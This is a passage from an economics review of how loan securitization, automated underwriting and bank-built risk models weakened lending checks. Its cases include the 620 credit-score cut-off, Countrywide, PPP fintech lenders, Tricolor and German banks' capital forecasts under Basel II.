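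Bubb and Kaufman object that the markets overlapped. In their sample of loans within the size limit, 18 percent belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to a private pool at another. A lender making such a loan could not have known which kind of buyer would take it. They also find jumps in defaults among loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, and among loans made in 2008 and 2009, after private securitization had collapsed. The jump in lending at 620 already existed in 1997–2000 and grew until at least 2010, while the private market rose and then almost disappeared.

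Looking only at low-documentation loans can also give a misleading estimate of what caused lenders' checking to change. Asking for fewer documents is itself a way of checking less, and the share of low-documentation loans jumps at credit scores of 620 and 660, so this restriction selects loans by how much checking they received.

The two sides also interpret the size of the effect differently. At one lender in the reply's data, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620, from a base above 90 percent, while the default rate rose by 10 points from about 12 percent. Bubb and Kaufman find it implausible that such a small change in sales could nearly double defaults. But the lender's stake is the share it keeps, which fell by more than a sixth (1.7 points from less than 10), so their argument is less decisive than it looks. Still, defaults would have to be extremely sensitive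 to that stake for the drop to explain the increase.

Keys and colleagues had also used laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey, which they believed temporarily made loans harder to sell. In their draft, the gap in defaults at 620 returned soon after the states relaxed these laws. But the laws also restricted risky lending directly. Georgia, for example, required some borrowers to receive counselling before they could take out a loan. Bubb and Kaufman found no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold, so this evidence cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

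The dispute does not undermine the findings that lenders checked loans less carefully above a credit score of 620 and that more of those loans failed. The claim that easier sales caused this is not well supported, because lenders had written instructions to change their checks at exactly that score and kept doing so after private buyers had left. Sales may still have affected low-documentation loans in the private market, but comparing loans on either side of the cut-off cannot isolate that effect.

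Bubb and Kaufman conclude that large buyers could, to some extent, control how lenders screened borrowers. Securitization could still have done harm. Lenders sold 91 percent of the loans within the size limit, on both sides of the cut-off. If selling nearly all of these loans had made lenders careless with every borrower, comparing borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 would not reveal it.

The jump is also evidence about automation, because files above 620 were more likely to pass through the software without a person reading them, and more of the resulting loans defaulted. Berg's study of mortgage reviews found a similar pattern, with more defaults among safer-rated loans that no risk manager had seen. In both cases, the model's rule determined which files people reviewed, so a weak application with a high enough score escaped scrutiny.

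### How selling loans can weaken a default model

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) covers the whole period in which securitization grew. Lenders sold about 30 percent of new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006. Rajan and colleagues argue that selling more loans led lenders to gather less soft information, and that default models failed because they assumed lenders would keep gathering it.

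In their theoretical model, a lender sees an applicant's hard information for free and can pay to learn more. It later sells a fixed proportion of its loans without knowing in advance which ones. Suppose 100 applicants have the same middling score, and 10 of them will default. A closer look costs $400 per applicant and catches 8 of the 10, and each default costs whoever holds the loan $10,000. Checking all 100 costs $40,000 and prevents losses of $80,000.

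If the lender sells 35 percent of its loans, it bears 65 percent of the losses, so checking saves it $52,000 and is worth the cost. If it sells 70 percent, checking saves it only $24,000, so the lender stops checking. The average proportion sold was roughly 35 percent in 1997–2000 and roughly 70 percent in the years after. The example leaves out the profit on each sale, which would give the lender even less reason to turn anyone away.

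In this theory, investors know that lenders have stopped checking borrowers, so they pay less for the loans. But a lender that kept checking couldn't prove it and would receive the same low price as everyone else. The moral hazard therefore persists even when everyone understands it.

### What interest rates revealed

Soft information leaves no record, so Rajan and colleagues looked for signs of it in interest rates. A lender that learns one of two borrowers with the same score has an insecure job will charge that borrower more or refuse the loan, while a lender that learns nothing will charge both the same rate. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50 percent by 2006.

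Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score. The spread shrank by about 6.8 percent a year for scores below 600 and by 2.5 percent for higher scores. Soft information matters more for borrowers with low scores, because a poor score can reflect either one piece of bad luck or a lasting inability to pay. Standard contracts could also have made all rates more uniform, but they would not obviously have affected these borrowers most.

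Defaults became harder to predict. If scores explained more because better credit bureau data on subprime borrowers had made them more accurate, defaults should have become easier to predict.

In the later version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) focus less on whether information is soft and more on whether investors receive it at all. A lender has reason to approve loans that look good on the reported variables even when unreported ones look bad, including those it could easily have recorded. They add that interest rates became worse predictors of default. Rates that once reflected a lender's private judgment came to contain only the information already in the score.

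### A model that missed the defaults

Rajan and colleagues next built a default model of the kind that investors and rating agencies used. They fitted it to loans made between 1997 and 2000, using credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and loan type, with separate estimates for full- and low-documentation loans. They used it to predict which later loans would default within two years.

The model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the shortfall grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003 on, they were also larger for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones.

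To see whether the model would have failed in any period, the researchers ran a placebo test, which repeats an analysis where the supposed cause is absent. They fitted a model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999, then added the 1999 data and predicted defaults on loans from 2000. Securitization had not yet taken off, and the average error was close to zero. The model could therefore predict defaults a year ahead when lenders' incentives stayed roughly constant. But the test covers only two calm years, so it cannot rule out every other change that might explain the model's later failure.

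Falling house prices are the most obvious alternative explanation. A borrower who loses his job can repay the loan by selling the house if it has gained value, but not if it is worth less than the debt. Rajan and colleagues refitted the model every year, then added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known at the time. The table shows by how many percentage points each version underpredicted defaults.

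| Default model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted every year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted every year, with actual house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Adding house prices to the refitted model left 59 percent of its error for 2005 loans and 40 percent for 2006 loans. It made little difference for loans made from 2001 to 2004. National house prices were still rising in the two years after those loans were made, and the model had already predicted too few defaults.

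The remaining half is an imprecise measure of carelessness. A state average doesn't show the towns where prices fell furthest, and a model fitted mostly to years of rising prices has little data on what happens when they fall. But the yearly refits gave the model an unrealistic advantage. To predict defaults on loans from 2005, it used two years of results for loans from 2004, which nobody had until the end of 2006.

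The comparison by documentation is more persuasive because it holds location roughly constant. About 82 percent of the zip codes with the most low-documentation loans were also among those with the most fully documented loans. If both groups of loans were equally exposed to the fall in house prices, that fall cannot explain why the model did worse on the low-documentation loans. However, borrowers who could not or would not document their income may have been more vulnerable to a downturn. The researchers say that the model's errors were still larger for low-documentation loans after they allowed for house prices.

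The researchers also considered whether cheaper funding had simply encouraged lenders to accept riskier people. If so, lenders should have charged the riskier borrowers more and interest rates should have spread out, but rates converged. The researchers also found no sign that borrowers with low scores had inflated them before applying. Temporarily inflated scores should fall soon after the loan, but drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, for whom the default model worked better.

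The study's main weakness is that it does not record how much each lender sold. It compares years when the whole market sold more loans with years when it sold fewer, and much else changed between those years. Its data also contain only securitized loans, so it cannot show whether the model worked better on loans that lenders kept in the same year. The pattern of errors fits moral hazard well, but a comparison of otherwise similar lenders would be stronger evidence.

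### Defaults that models missed after the boom

If securitization explains why the models failed, they should work better without it. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested this with millions of American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. The models continued to fail even after private securitization pools, which had taken about 42 percent of new mortgages in 2006, almost vanished in 2008.

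A model fitted to home-purchase loans from 2006 predicted 37 percent too few defaults for 2007. Adding the actual later path of house prices, interest rates and unemployment reduced the error to 12 percent. But with the same kind of information, a model fitted to loans from 2009 predicted 42 percent too many defaults for 2015. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees to detect complicated patterns, usually did worse than the traditional statistical model, so its greater flexibility did not make up for training data from a different economy.

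Kiefer and Mayock conclude that the growth of private securitization is an unsatisfying explanation for the failed forecasts. They attribute the failures to changes in how a borrower's recorded characteristics relate to later shocks, such as a lost job or a fall in the value of the house. Their result means that a failed forecast alone is not evidence of moral hazard, just as Khoei's pandemic losses were not.

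It does not refute the narrower argument, though. Lenders still sold most of their mortgages after 2008, mainly through Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and a government agency, so the lender and the party bearing the losses were still usually different. Models fitted during the crisis later predicted too many defaults, as would happen if the economy improved or lenders became more careful. Rajan and colleagues found that models consistently predicted too few defaults, and that the errors grew as lenders sold more of their loans and were largest where a lender's own knowledge was most useful. One would expect that combination from moral hazard but not from a general instability in default models.

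### When every input is true

The 100 applicants with the same score show how a model can fail without any false data. While the lender checks them, it rejects 8 of the 10 who would default and makes 92 loans, of which 2 default. A model fitted to those records predicts a default rate of about 2 percent for this score. When the lender stops checking, it makes 100 loans and 10 default, almost five times the predicted rate, even though every score and income in the files is correct.

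The original figure of 2 percent reflected both the borrowers and the lender's care, but it was recorded as if it depended on the score alone. Rajan and colleagues call this a case of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a relationship found in past data can break down when a change in policy leads people to behave differently. A scoring model's own success can cause such a change. Investors who trust a default model can buy loans made to borrowers they know nothing about. Loans then become easier to sell, which gives lenders less reason to do the checking on which the model's past accuracy depended.

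This differs from the gaming that Frankel and Kartik describe, in which some applicants improve their own figures. Checking every number against a tax return would prevent applicants from reporting false incomes, but it would not restore the judgment that a lender no longer makes. In practice the two problems overlap, since some loan files in the boom also contained false figures. Rajan and colleagues treat a lender's failure to notice an inflated house valuation as another loss of soft information. Agarwal and Ben-David found a similar breakdown inside a single bank, where credit scores stopped predicting defaults once officers earned a bonus for volume.

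Rajan and colleagues argue that training on a longer history can make the error worse, because it mixes loans from careful lenders with loans from careless ones. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on both good and bad economic years generally made the traditional model more stable, although it did little for the random forest. Both can be true if a longer history improves a model's predictions in recessions but not after a change in lenders' incentives that has never happened before.

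Refitting the model helps, but only after the damage has had time to appear. A model that predicts defaults over two years needs two years of results from the new kind of loan, and lenders can make many loans in that time. Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60 percent in November 2007, after the subprime lending boom had ended. Rajan and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately cautious forecasts whenever incentives have changed and the results are not yet known. They give the same warning about international banking rules that base a bank's required capital partly on such models.

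## Loan files checked against outside records and in court

Rajan and colleagues built default models that relied on the figures in loan files being true. Many files from the mortgage boom contained false figures, which researchers found by checking the files against records that neither the borrower nor the seller controlled. For example, a credit bureau gets its information about a second mortgage from the company that collects the payments, so its record doesn't depend on the loan file.

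The researchers take a loan from the data that investors received and find it in a credit bureau's files or a public property register, using details such as its size, date and location. They then compare one fact in the two records. If the two disagree, one of them is wrong.

A discrepancy can also come from a typing error or from matching a loan to the wrong person. Like other honest errors, these should occur in both directions. They should also do little to predict default, since a stranger's debts have no bearing on whether this borrower pays. If loans with a discrepancy default much more often than similar loans, many of the discrepancies are probably real rather than typing or matching errors.

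Matching loan files to outside records cannot expose a lie about something those records do not cover. It also does not show who made a false entry, so researchers have to work out which parties knew the truth.

### Second loans, occupancy and appraisals

Suppose a buyer takes out a $160,000 mortgage on a $200,000 house. The loan-to-value ratio is 80 percent, and the other $40,000 appears to be the buyer's own money. If the buyer borrowed that $40,000 with a second loan on the same house, the true ratio is 100 percent. If prices then fall 10 percent, the buyer owes $20,000 more than the house is worth, but the loan file still shows a 20 percent down payment.

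*Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) found false information about the borrower's equity in the house in 7–14 percent of the mortgages it studied. These loans defaulted 70 percent more often than similar loans. Every reputable seller in the data had sold securities containing them.

Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, looked for signs of three kinds of falsehood: second loans omitted from the file, owners who falsely claimed to live in the house, and appraisals that overstated its value. Occupancy matters because people try harder to keep their own home than a house they bought to rent out or resell. About 48 percent of the loans showed at least one sign, and those loans were 51 percent more likely to fall behind on payments.

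Most of the difference between 14 and 48 percent probably comes from the appraisals. Researchers can establish from a property register whether a second loan exists, but they can't look up what a house was worth, so they have to compare the appraisal with a statistical estimate. Because that estimate may miss a new kitchen or a leaking roof, the 14 percent figure is more reliable.

Other evidence suggests that appraisers aimed at a target. UT Austin's *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020) reports that the appraisal exactly matched the loan in 45 percent of securitized loans, although industry guidelines warned against fitting appraisals to loan amounts. Appraisers depended on lenders for business, and one whose valuations were repeatedly too low could expect less work.

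Griffin and Maturana also found that misreporting was about as common in loans with full documentation as in those with little, even though the extra defaults above the 620 cut-off appeared mainly in low-documentation loans. Investors who felt safer with full documentation had less protection than they thought, because a payslip proves income but does not reveal a second mortgage or an inflated appraisal.

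### Who knew that the entries were false

In two thirds of the cases of undisclosed second loans that Griffin and Maturana identified, the same company had made both loans, so the borrower could hardly have hidden the second one from it. Yet the information did not reach investors. Piskorski and colleagues likewise conclude that the false entries probably appeared late in the chain, after the borrower had applied.

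Responsibility for the other two falsehoods is less clear. A borrower who claims to live in the house may get a lower interest rate and so has a motive to lie, and the lender may not know. An appraiser overstates a value, but often because a lender wants the sale to go through. Strauss (2016), in a CFA Institute digest of Griffin and Maturana's study, says that homebuyers, appraisers, lenders and the investment banks that assembled the securities all contributed. According to UT Austin, many of those banks admitted in settlements with the Department of Justice that they had knowingly put false figures in the documents they gave investors. Such an admission is stronger evidence than an accusation, although a bank negotiates its wording and no court tests it.

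*Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, a draft by Yavas and Zhu, suggests that lenders hiding second loans to sell the first ones does not fully explain the errors in loan records. Over 27 percent of the loans that lenders kept had a second loan attached, as did over 33 percent of those they securitized, and the records understated more than 40 percent of these second loans. If the misreporting rate was similar in both groups, roughly one in nine of the loans lenders kept had a misreported second loan. Lenders bore the losses on these loans and had no reason to deceive themselves, so poor record-keeping, or borrowers who took a second loan elsewhere, must account for part of the problem.

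Economists also disagree about how much the false entries mattered. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a response to an early version of the study by Piskorski and colleagues, argues that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions and probably did not play a significant part in the crisis. Griffin's survey of the research, *Ten Years of Evidence* (2021), reaches the opposite conclusion. He notes that misreporting strongly predicted which securities would do badly but was not reflected in their prices, which suggests that buyers of the safest-rated securities did not know about it.

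A rough calculation shows why the size of the estimate matters. Imagine a pool in which an investor who believes the files expects 20 of every 100 loans to default. If 10 percent of the loans are false and default 70 percent more often, the true number is

90 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.34 = 21.4.

That loss is substantial but not catastrophic. Applying Griffin and Maturana's figures to defaults gives about 25. Neither result is close to the error of more than 25 percentage points that Rajan and colleagues found in the simplest default model for loans from 2006, so false entries of these kinds can explain only part of that model's failure.

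The mortgage studies support the conclusion that some parties gained from the false entries and others paid for them, which is enough for moral hazard. They also show that the hard information automated underwriting depends on was often false, and that the lender sometimes knew it. They do not compare loans that software approved with loans that people approved, so they cannot show whether automation made misreporting more common.

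### Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane

Court files can show how a lender organised its work and what its managers knew. The Countrywide case is especially useful because the lender removed human underwriters, relied on software and based pay on loan volume at the same time.

According to a 2016 opinion by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, Countrywide set out to transform its subprime division, Full Spectrum Lending, after the subprime market collapsed in 2007. The division would make prime loans, meaning loans to borrowers with good credit, and sell them to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In August 2007 it introduced a process called the High Speed Swim Lane, also known as the Hustle, which it expanded in October.

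According to the trial court, Countrywide shifted the main responsibility for approving loans from underwriters, who focused on quality, to loan specialists, who focused on volume and used automated underwriting software. Bilzin Sumberg's *Fraud Verdict Against Countrywide, BofA Upheld* (2015), a law firm's account, adds that the program rewarded staff for loan volume and reportedly removed the steps that protected quality. This is close to Inderst's model of the loan officer as a salesperson, but that model depends on true data, and Countrywide had removed many of the people who might have checked the data.

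The loans were poor. Midpage (2015), a summary of the trial judge's later order, reports three measures of how poor:

| Who reviewed the loans | Finding |
|---|---|
| Countrywide's internal quality-assurance staff | Share rated "high risk" rose above 80 percent |
| Quality-control auditors | About 30 percent severely unsatisfactory |
| The government's experts at trial | About 42.8 percent materially defective |

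The measures differ because each reviewer used its own definition, and a "high risk" rating does not necessarily mean the loan was unfit for sale. The findings of Countrywide's own reviewers carry more weight than those of the government's experts, who worked for one side of the lawsuit, because Countrywide's reviewers had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not inspect every loan and relied on Countrywide's promise that the loans were of "investment quality".

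Edward O'Donnell began the case as a whistleblower suit, and the Department of Justice pursued it under a law that allows civil penalties for frauds affecting banks. Because the case was civil, nobody faced prison. The defendants were Countrywide; Bank of America, which had bought Countrywide in 2008; and Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer. On October 23, 2013, after a four-week trial, the jury found Countrywide and Mairone liable for fraud, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Judge Rakoff Fines Countrywide, Bank of America $1.2 Billion*. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *Over $1 Billion in Penalties Imposed by the Court* (2014) lists penalties of $1,267,491,770 for the companies and $1 million for Mairone.

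The trial judge, Jed Rakoff, refused the defendants' request to set the verdict aside. In his *Memorandum Order* (Rakoff, 2015), he wrote that the division had made loans so fast, in such volume and with so little regard for quality that some were virtually certain to fall short of what Countrywide had promised.

In May 2016 the Second Circuit reversed the judgment, including the penalties. Lexis Legal News (2016) reports that the jury had no legally sufficient basis for finding that Countrywide had fraudulent intent when it made its statements. Midpage's *United States Ex Rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* (2016) explains that Countrywide's contracts promised each loan would be of investment quality when it was delivered, and that the government treated the sale of bad loans under those contracts as fraud, which made the timing of any intent decisive.

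A promise is fraudulent only if the person making it already intends to break it. A builder who signs a contract intending to use good cement, then secretly switches to cheap cement a year later, has broken the contract but did not lie when he signed it. The government had not proved that anyone at Countrywide intended to deliver bad loans when the company made its promises, so deliberately breaking them later was at most a breach of contract.

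The jury's verdict therefore no longer stands, and no court has established fraud in the High Speed Swim Lane. But the appeal was decided on intent, and the judges did not conclude that the loans were good. The audit findings remain useful evidence of careless lending. They cannot show how much of it the software caused, because Countrywide changed the decision maker, the speed and the pay at the same time.

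The ruling also shows how the law can leave room for moral hazard. A deployer may sign a contract while it still checks its loans carefully, then automate the process and stop checking. Unless the deployer makes new false statements, the buyer may have to rely on the contract, which in this market usually meant demanding that the lender buy back the bad loans.

### Lenders that earned fees while the government took the risk

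In April 2020 the US government launched the Paycheck Protection Program to help small businesses keep paying their staff during the pandemic. Private lenders checked the applications and made the loans, which the government guaranteed. If a business spent the money as the rules required, the government also repaid the loan. Lenders earned a fee for each loan and ordinarily lost nothing if the borrower turned out to be a fraud, because the government bore the loss.

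Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched the program's loans for signs of misreporting. They compared traditional banks with fintech lenders, which take applications through websites and apps and rely on software to screen them. Their main tests look for

- companies that do not appear in the state business registers where they should,
- several businesses with loans at one residential address,
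- pay per employee far above the norm for the industry and area, and
- a job count that differs widely from the one the same business gave to another relief program.

About 12 percent of all loans showed at least one of these signs. The share was 23 percent among fintech loans, which implies 7 or 8 percent at traditional banks.

None of the tests proves fraud. A company may have registered under another name, and a job count can change between two applications. In their 2021 draft of the study, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan therefore check whether the signs of fraud are more common where a dishonest applicant had the most to gain.

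The program lent two and a half months of pay and ignored any pay above $100,000 a year. A self-employed person could borrow at most

$100,000 / 12 × 2.5 = $20,833.

Someone inventing a business would do best to claim earnings of exactly $100,000, the limit. Many honest people who earned more would also end up at the limit, so a cluster of loans there is weak evidence of fraud on its own. But all four signs became abruptly more common at the limit, and the jump was much larger for fintech lenders. The signs were also more common at round amounts, which people who make up figures tend to choose.

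The draft also compares the number of loans in each industry and county with the number of businesses the Census Bureau counted there in 2019. New businesses could explain a small excess of loans, but hardly twice as many loans as businesses. The following table gives these and other figures from the draft.

| | Fintech lenders | Traditional lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Loans (millions) | 3.1 | 7.6 |
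| Median loan | $18,700 | $20,800 |
| Median pay per job implied by the loan | $62,800 | $38,700 |
| Borrowers organised as corporations or limited liability companies | 22.8% | 65.8% |
| Loans in 2021 to businesses that already had one from the program | 25.9% | 60.1% |
| Loans in excess of the number of businesses | 35.6% | 13.1% |
| Loans in excess of twice the number of businesses | 28.6% | 7.4% |

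In a sample of 150,000 borrowers, those who used fintech lenders were more than 3.5 times as likely to have a felony record as the other borrowers. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because people with a record may find it harder to get a bank account and so turn to an online lender for an honest loan.

Fintech lenders objected that the program's rules let them rely on what applicants certified, and that the government wanted the money paid out quickly. They also said they served tiny firms that banks had turned away, and that such firms can look odd in statistical tests. The table shows that fintech and bank borrowers were clearly different. But sole traders can't fail the business-register test, which covers only corporations and limited liability companies, and the address test doesn't flag a single business run from a home. If anything, this mix of customers should have reduced the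 number of fintech loans that the register test flagged.

The draft discloses that Griffin owns companies that do research and consulting for fraud investigations, which gives him a financial interest in the subject. The program's data are public, though, so critics can repeat the tests.

### Why fintech lenders differed from one another

Traditional banks earned fees on the same terms and had the same government guarantee, yet far fewer of their loans looked suspicious, so the incentive to be careless cannot explain the whole difference. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks already knew many of their customers, already had programs to detect money laundering, and had more of a reputation to lose.

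The fintech lenders differed widely, so automation cannot explain all of the misreporting either. At two large ones, more than 45 percent of loans showed at least one sign of misreporting, about twice the fintech average in the published study. All the lenders took applications online, so the checks they chose to run, and the applicants those checks attracted or put off, probably mattered more than the use of software. Similarly, students in the experiment by Maréchal and colleagues were more likely to choose the online form if they had claimed more winning tosses.

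Griffin and colleagues found no evidence that lenders tried to reduce misreporting, even after the program's inspector general warned of fraud. This is harder to defend than misreporting in the rush of April 2020, because a lender that had made honest mistakes then should have improved. Lenders with high misreporting rates in 2020 had even higher rates in 2021 and made more loans. They often gave a second loan to a borrower whose first had looked suspicious. Three of the largest fintech lenders, Cross River, Capital Plus and Harvest, had high and rising misreporting rates and each earned more than $900 million in fees.

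The lender's fee on a $20,833 loan also rose at the end of 2020, from 5 percent, or about $1,040, to $2,500. Congress wanted to encourage lending to very small businesses, but the higher fee also made it more profitable to approve loans to fictitious ones. Fintech lenders' share of new loans rose from 1.4 percent in the program's first week to more than 70 percent at the end of April 2021. By 2021, according to the published study, suspicious lending by fintechs was four times its level at the start of the program.

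The government did little to make up for the missing checks. It forgave suspicious loans at about the same rate as others, so taxpayers bore most of the cost.

### Wider access for Black-owned firms

Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied the same program in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024) and reached a more favorable view of automation. Black-owned firms got most of their loans from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their own processing, they too began lending more to Black-owned firms. The researchers found that the pattern could not be fully explained by differences in fraud rates, in how firms applied, or in their existing ties to banks.

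The change within banks is the most convincing evidence, because it comes from comparing each bank with its own earlier lending. Because the guarantee meant that a bank would lose nothing on a default, the bank could not defend unequal treatment by saying that it was avoiding risky borrowers. Automation seems to have helped partly by making small loans worth processing and partly by taking the decision away from biased employees.

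These findings are compatible with those of Griffin and colleagues. Replacing a person with software can remove prejudice, along with someone who might have noticed that a business did not exist. Loans would be easier to get both for an honest barber whom a bank had ignored and for a stranger who had invented a barbershop. Griffin and colleagues leave it to later research to weigh the wider access against the fraud.

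### The Kabbage settlement

In May 2024 the Department of Justice announced that Kabbage, an online small-business lender that was by then bankrupt, had agreed to settle the government's civil claims over its conduct in the program. The two settlements were worth up to $120 million in total.

One settlement concerned the government's allegations that Kabbage had removed steps from its usual underwriting to process more applications and earn more fees, and had knowingly relied on automated tools too weak to detect fraud. The other concerned allegations that it had miscalculated the size of tens of thousands of loans, for example by counting some taxes twice, and had kept approving loans with such errors after learning of them. If this is true, applicants who entered every figure correctly could still have received too much money.

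The settlements resolved the allegations without a court deciding whether they were true. A bankrupt company may settle because a trial would use up what it has left. The allegations describe moral hazard, but they are weaker evidence than an audit or a verdict.

### Tricolor and the data it sent its funders

Tricolor, a Texas company, sold used cars and lent customers the money to buy them. It advertised that it used AI to judge borrowers with little or no credit history. It filed for bankruptcy on September 10, 2025, and prosecutors have since accused its executives of falsifying the loan data it sent to banks and investors.

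Tricolor paid for its lending by borrowing from banks against its customers' loans and by selling bonds backed by such loans. *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025) alleges that from about 2018 executives pledged the same loans to more than one lender and altered the details of nearly worthless loans to make them appear to meet the lenders' requirements. By August 2025 the company had allegedly pledged $2.2 billion of collateral but had only $1.4 billion.

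Pledging a loan twice is hard to detect because each bank's own file looks correct. If two banks each advance Tricolor $8,000 against the same $10,000 car loan, Tricolor has $16,000 and the banks share a claim on $10,000. The fraud becomes visible only when someone compares the two files.

Prosecutors say lenders began asking about the collateral in the summer of 2025. In a recorded call that August, the founder and chief executive, Daniel Chu, allegedly suggested explaining some discrepancies with a made-up policy of letting customers postpone payments. He worried about what would happen if the lenders "sent an auditor and they said, pull this up on your screen". The company paid him $6.25 million that month, the last installments of a $15 million bonus.

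Three of the four executives have pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. Jerome Kollar, the chief financial officer, and Ameryn Seibold, another finance executive, entered their pleas in December 2025. David Goodgame, the chief operating officer, first pleaded not guilty but changed his plea on June 24, 2026, as Transport Topics' *Former Tricolor COO Pleads Guilty to Fraud Charges* reports. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence than an indictment, although witnesses who hope for a lighter sentence have a reason to blame someone else.

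Chu pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for October 19, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Tricolor Founder Daniel Chu Gets October Trial on Fraud Charges*, 2026). The defendants had asked for a later date, which prosecutors opposed (Lee, *Subprime Fraud of Tricolor Led to SDNY Presser*, 2026). In August the judge refused to dismiss the most serious charge, running a criminal enterprise, but did not decide whether it was true (Law360, *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*). On September 24 Chu asked the judge to exclude evidence from searches of his communications, arguing that the searches had violated his constitutional rights (Law360, *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants In Fraud Case*).

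The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, brought a separate civil case against Chu, Kollar and Seibold on August 18, 2026 (Newsfile, *SEC Charges Former Executives With Fraud in Connection With $1.9 Billion Collapse*, 2026). It alleges that they filled bond pools with dead loans, as Romero puts it in *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole* (2026). Investors were still waiting for about $945 million, according to Pape's *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud* (2026).

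The accusations concern allegedly false data about loans that Tricolor had already made, not its AI underwriting, so they are not evidence of whether the AI chose borrowers well. Tricolor was the deployer when it judged its customers and the data supplier when it reported to its funders, and it could gain from false data only as the supplier. Carefully examining the AI system would not have shown a bank whether the same loan was on another bank's list.

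## Rating models whose builders and users profit from a good rating

Prosecutors accuse Tricolor's executives of altering data about its loans. A company can also improve a rating without falsifying any data, by adjusting the model that produces the rating or by choosing whichever of two models gives the better one. Banks, credit rating agencies and mortgage lenders have all had the chance to do this.

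### Banks that calculate their own capital requirements

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners. If a bank lends €100 and €8 of that is capital, it can lose €8 before its depositors, or the public insurer that protects them, lose anything. Owners often prefer to put in less because others will bear part of the loss if the bank fails, so regulators set a minimum.

Until 2007 an unsecured loan to a German company required €8 of capital per €100, however safe the company was. Loans to riskier companies earned more interest but required no more capital, so banks had a reason to prefer them. Regulators tried to correct this with Basel II, an international agreement that let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a company will default within a year. A formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement. An estimate of 0.38 percent, the median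 in the German data, requires €5.19 per €100 of unsecured lending, and an estimate of 0.54 percent requires €6.09. The bank therefore both builds and uses the model, and it needs less capital if the model underestimates the chance of default.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, tested whether German banks took advantage of this. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the models, which were expensive to set up. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, which took up to five years. During that time, a bank's capital depended on its own forecasts for some loans and on the fixed rule for others, and the bank reported forecasts for both.

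Two banks might therefore lend to the same toolmaker in the same year, one from an approved portfolio and the other from one still awaiting approval. Both would be forecasting the same event, because a German company that defaults on one loan generally counts as being in default on all of them. In the 2021 version of their study, Behn and colleagues report that default forecasts for the same company were 22 to 29 percent lower when they were used to set the bank's capital requirement. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for differences between the banks.

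The lower forecasts could still have been more accurate, so the researchers compared them with actual outcomes. The table covers loans by the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Forecast determines capital | Forecast does not determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of default within a year (%) | 1.76 | 2.62 |
| Companies that defaulted (%) | 2.59 | 2.17 |
| Average interest rate (%) | 8.8 | 7.9 |
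| Yearly loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |

The forecasts that determined capital were too low in all five years, which included both a recession and a recovery. The other forecasts were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, as one would expect in an improving economy from models fitted to past data.

### Larger errors where the gain was larger

Under the Basel formula, required capital rises fastest with the forecast default rate for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in a low forecast saves a lot of capital. Behn and colleagues sorted the model-based loans into four equal groups by forecast and calculated how much capital the banks would have needed if they had forecast the actual default rates.

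| Forecast chance of default | Actual defaults divided by forecast | Capital per €100 on the bank's forecast (€) | Capital per €100 on actual defaults (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

On these figures, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of the loans, 76 percent more than they held against it. The safest-looking group accounts for €24.4 billion of the extra capital.

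The table probably exaggerates the pattern. Even an unbiased model makes random errors, and sorting loans by forecast concentrates underestimates in the top row and overestimates in the bottom row. But random error alone should have made defaults in the riskiest group lower than forecast, and they were higher.

Comparing banks avoids this problem. Banks with little capital to spare gain most from a lower requirement, and they reported lower forecasts than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year. Among the quarter of loans from the best-capitalised banks, the underestimation disappeared and even reversed. Banks that earned more of their income outside lending, and so had less to gain, also reported higher forecasts.

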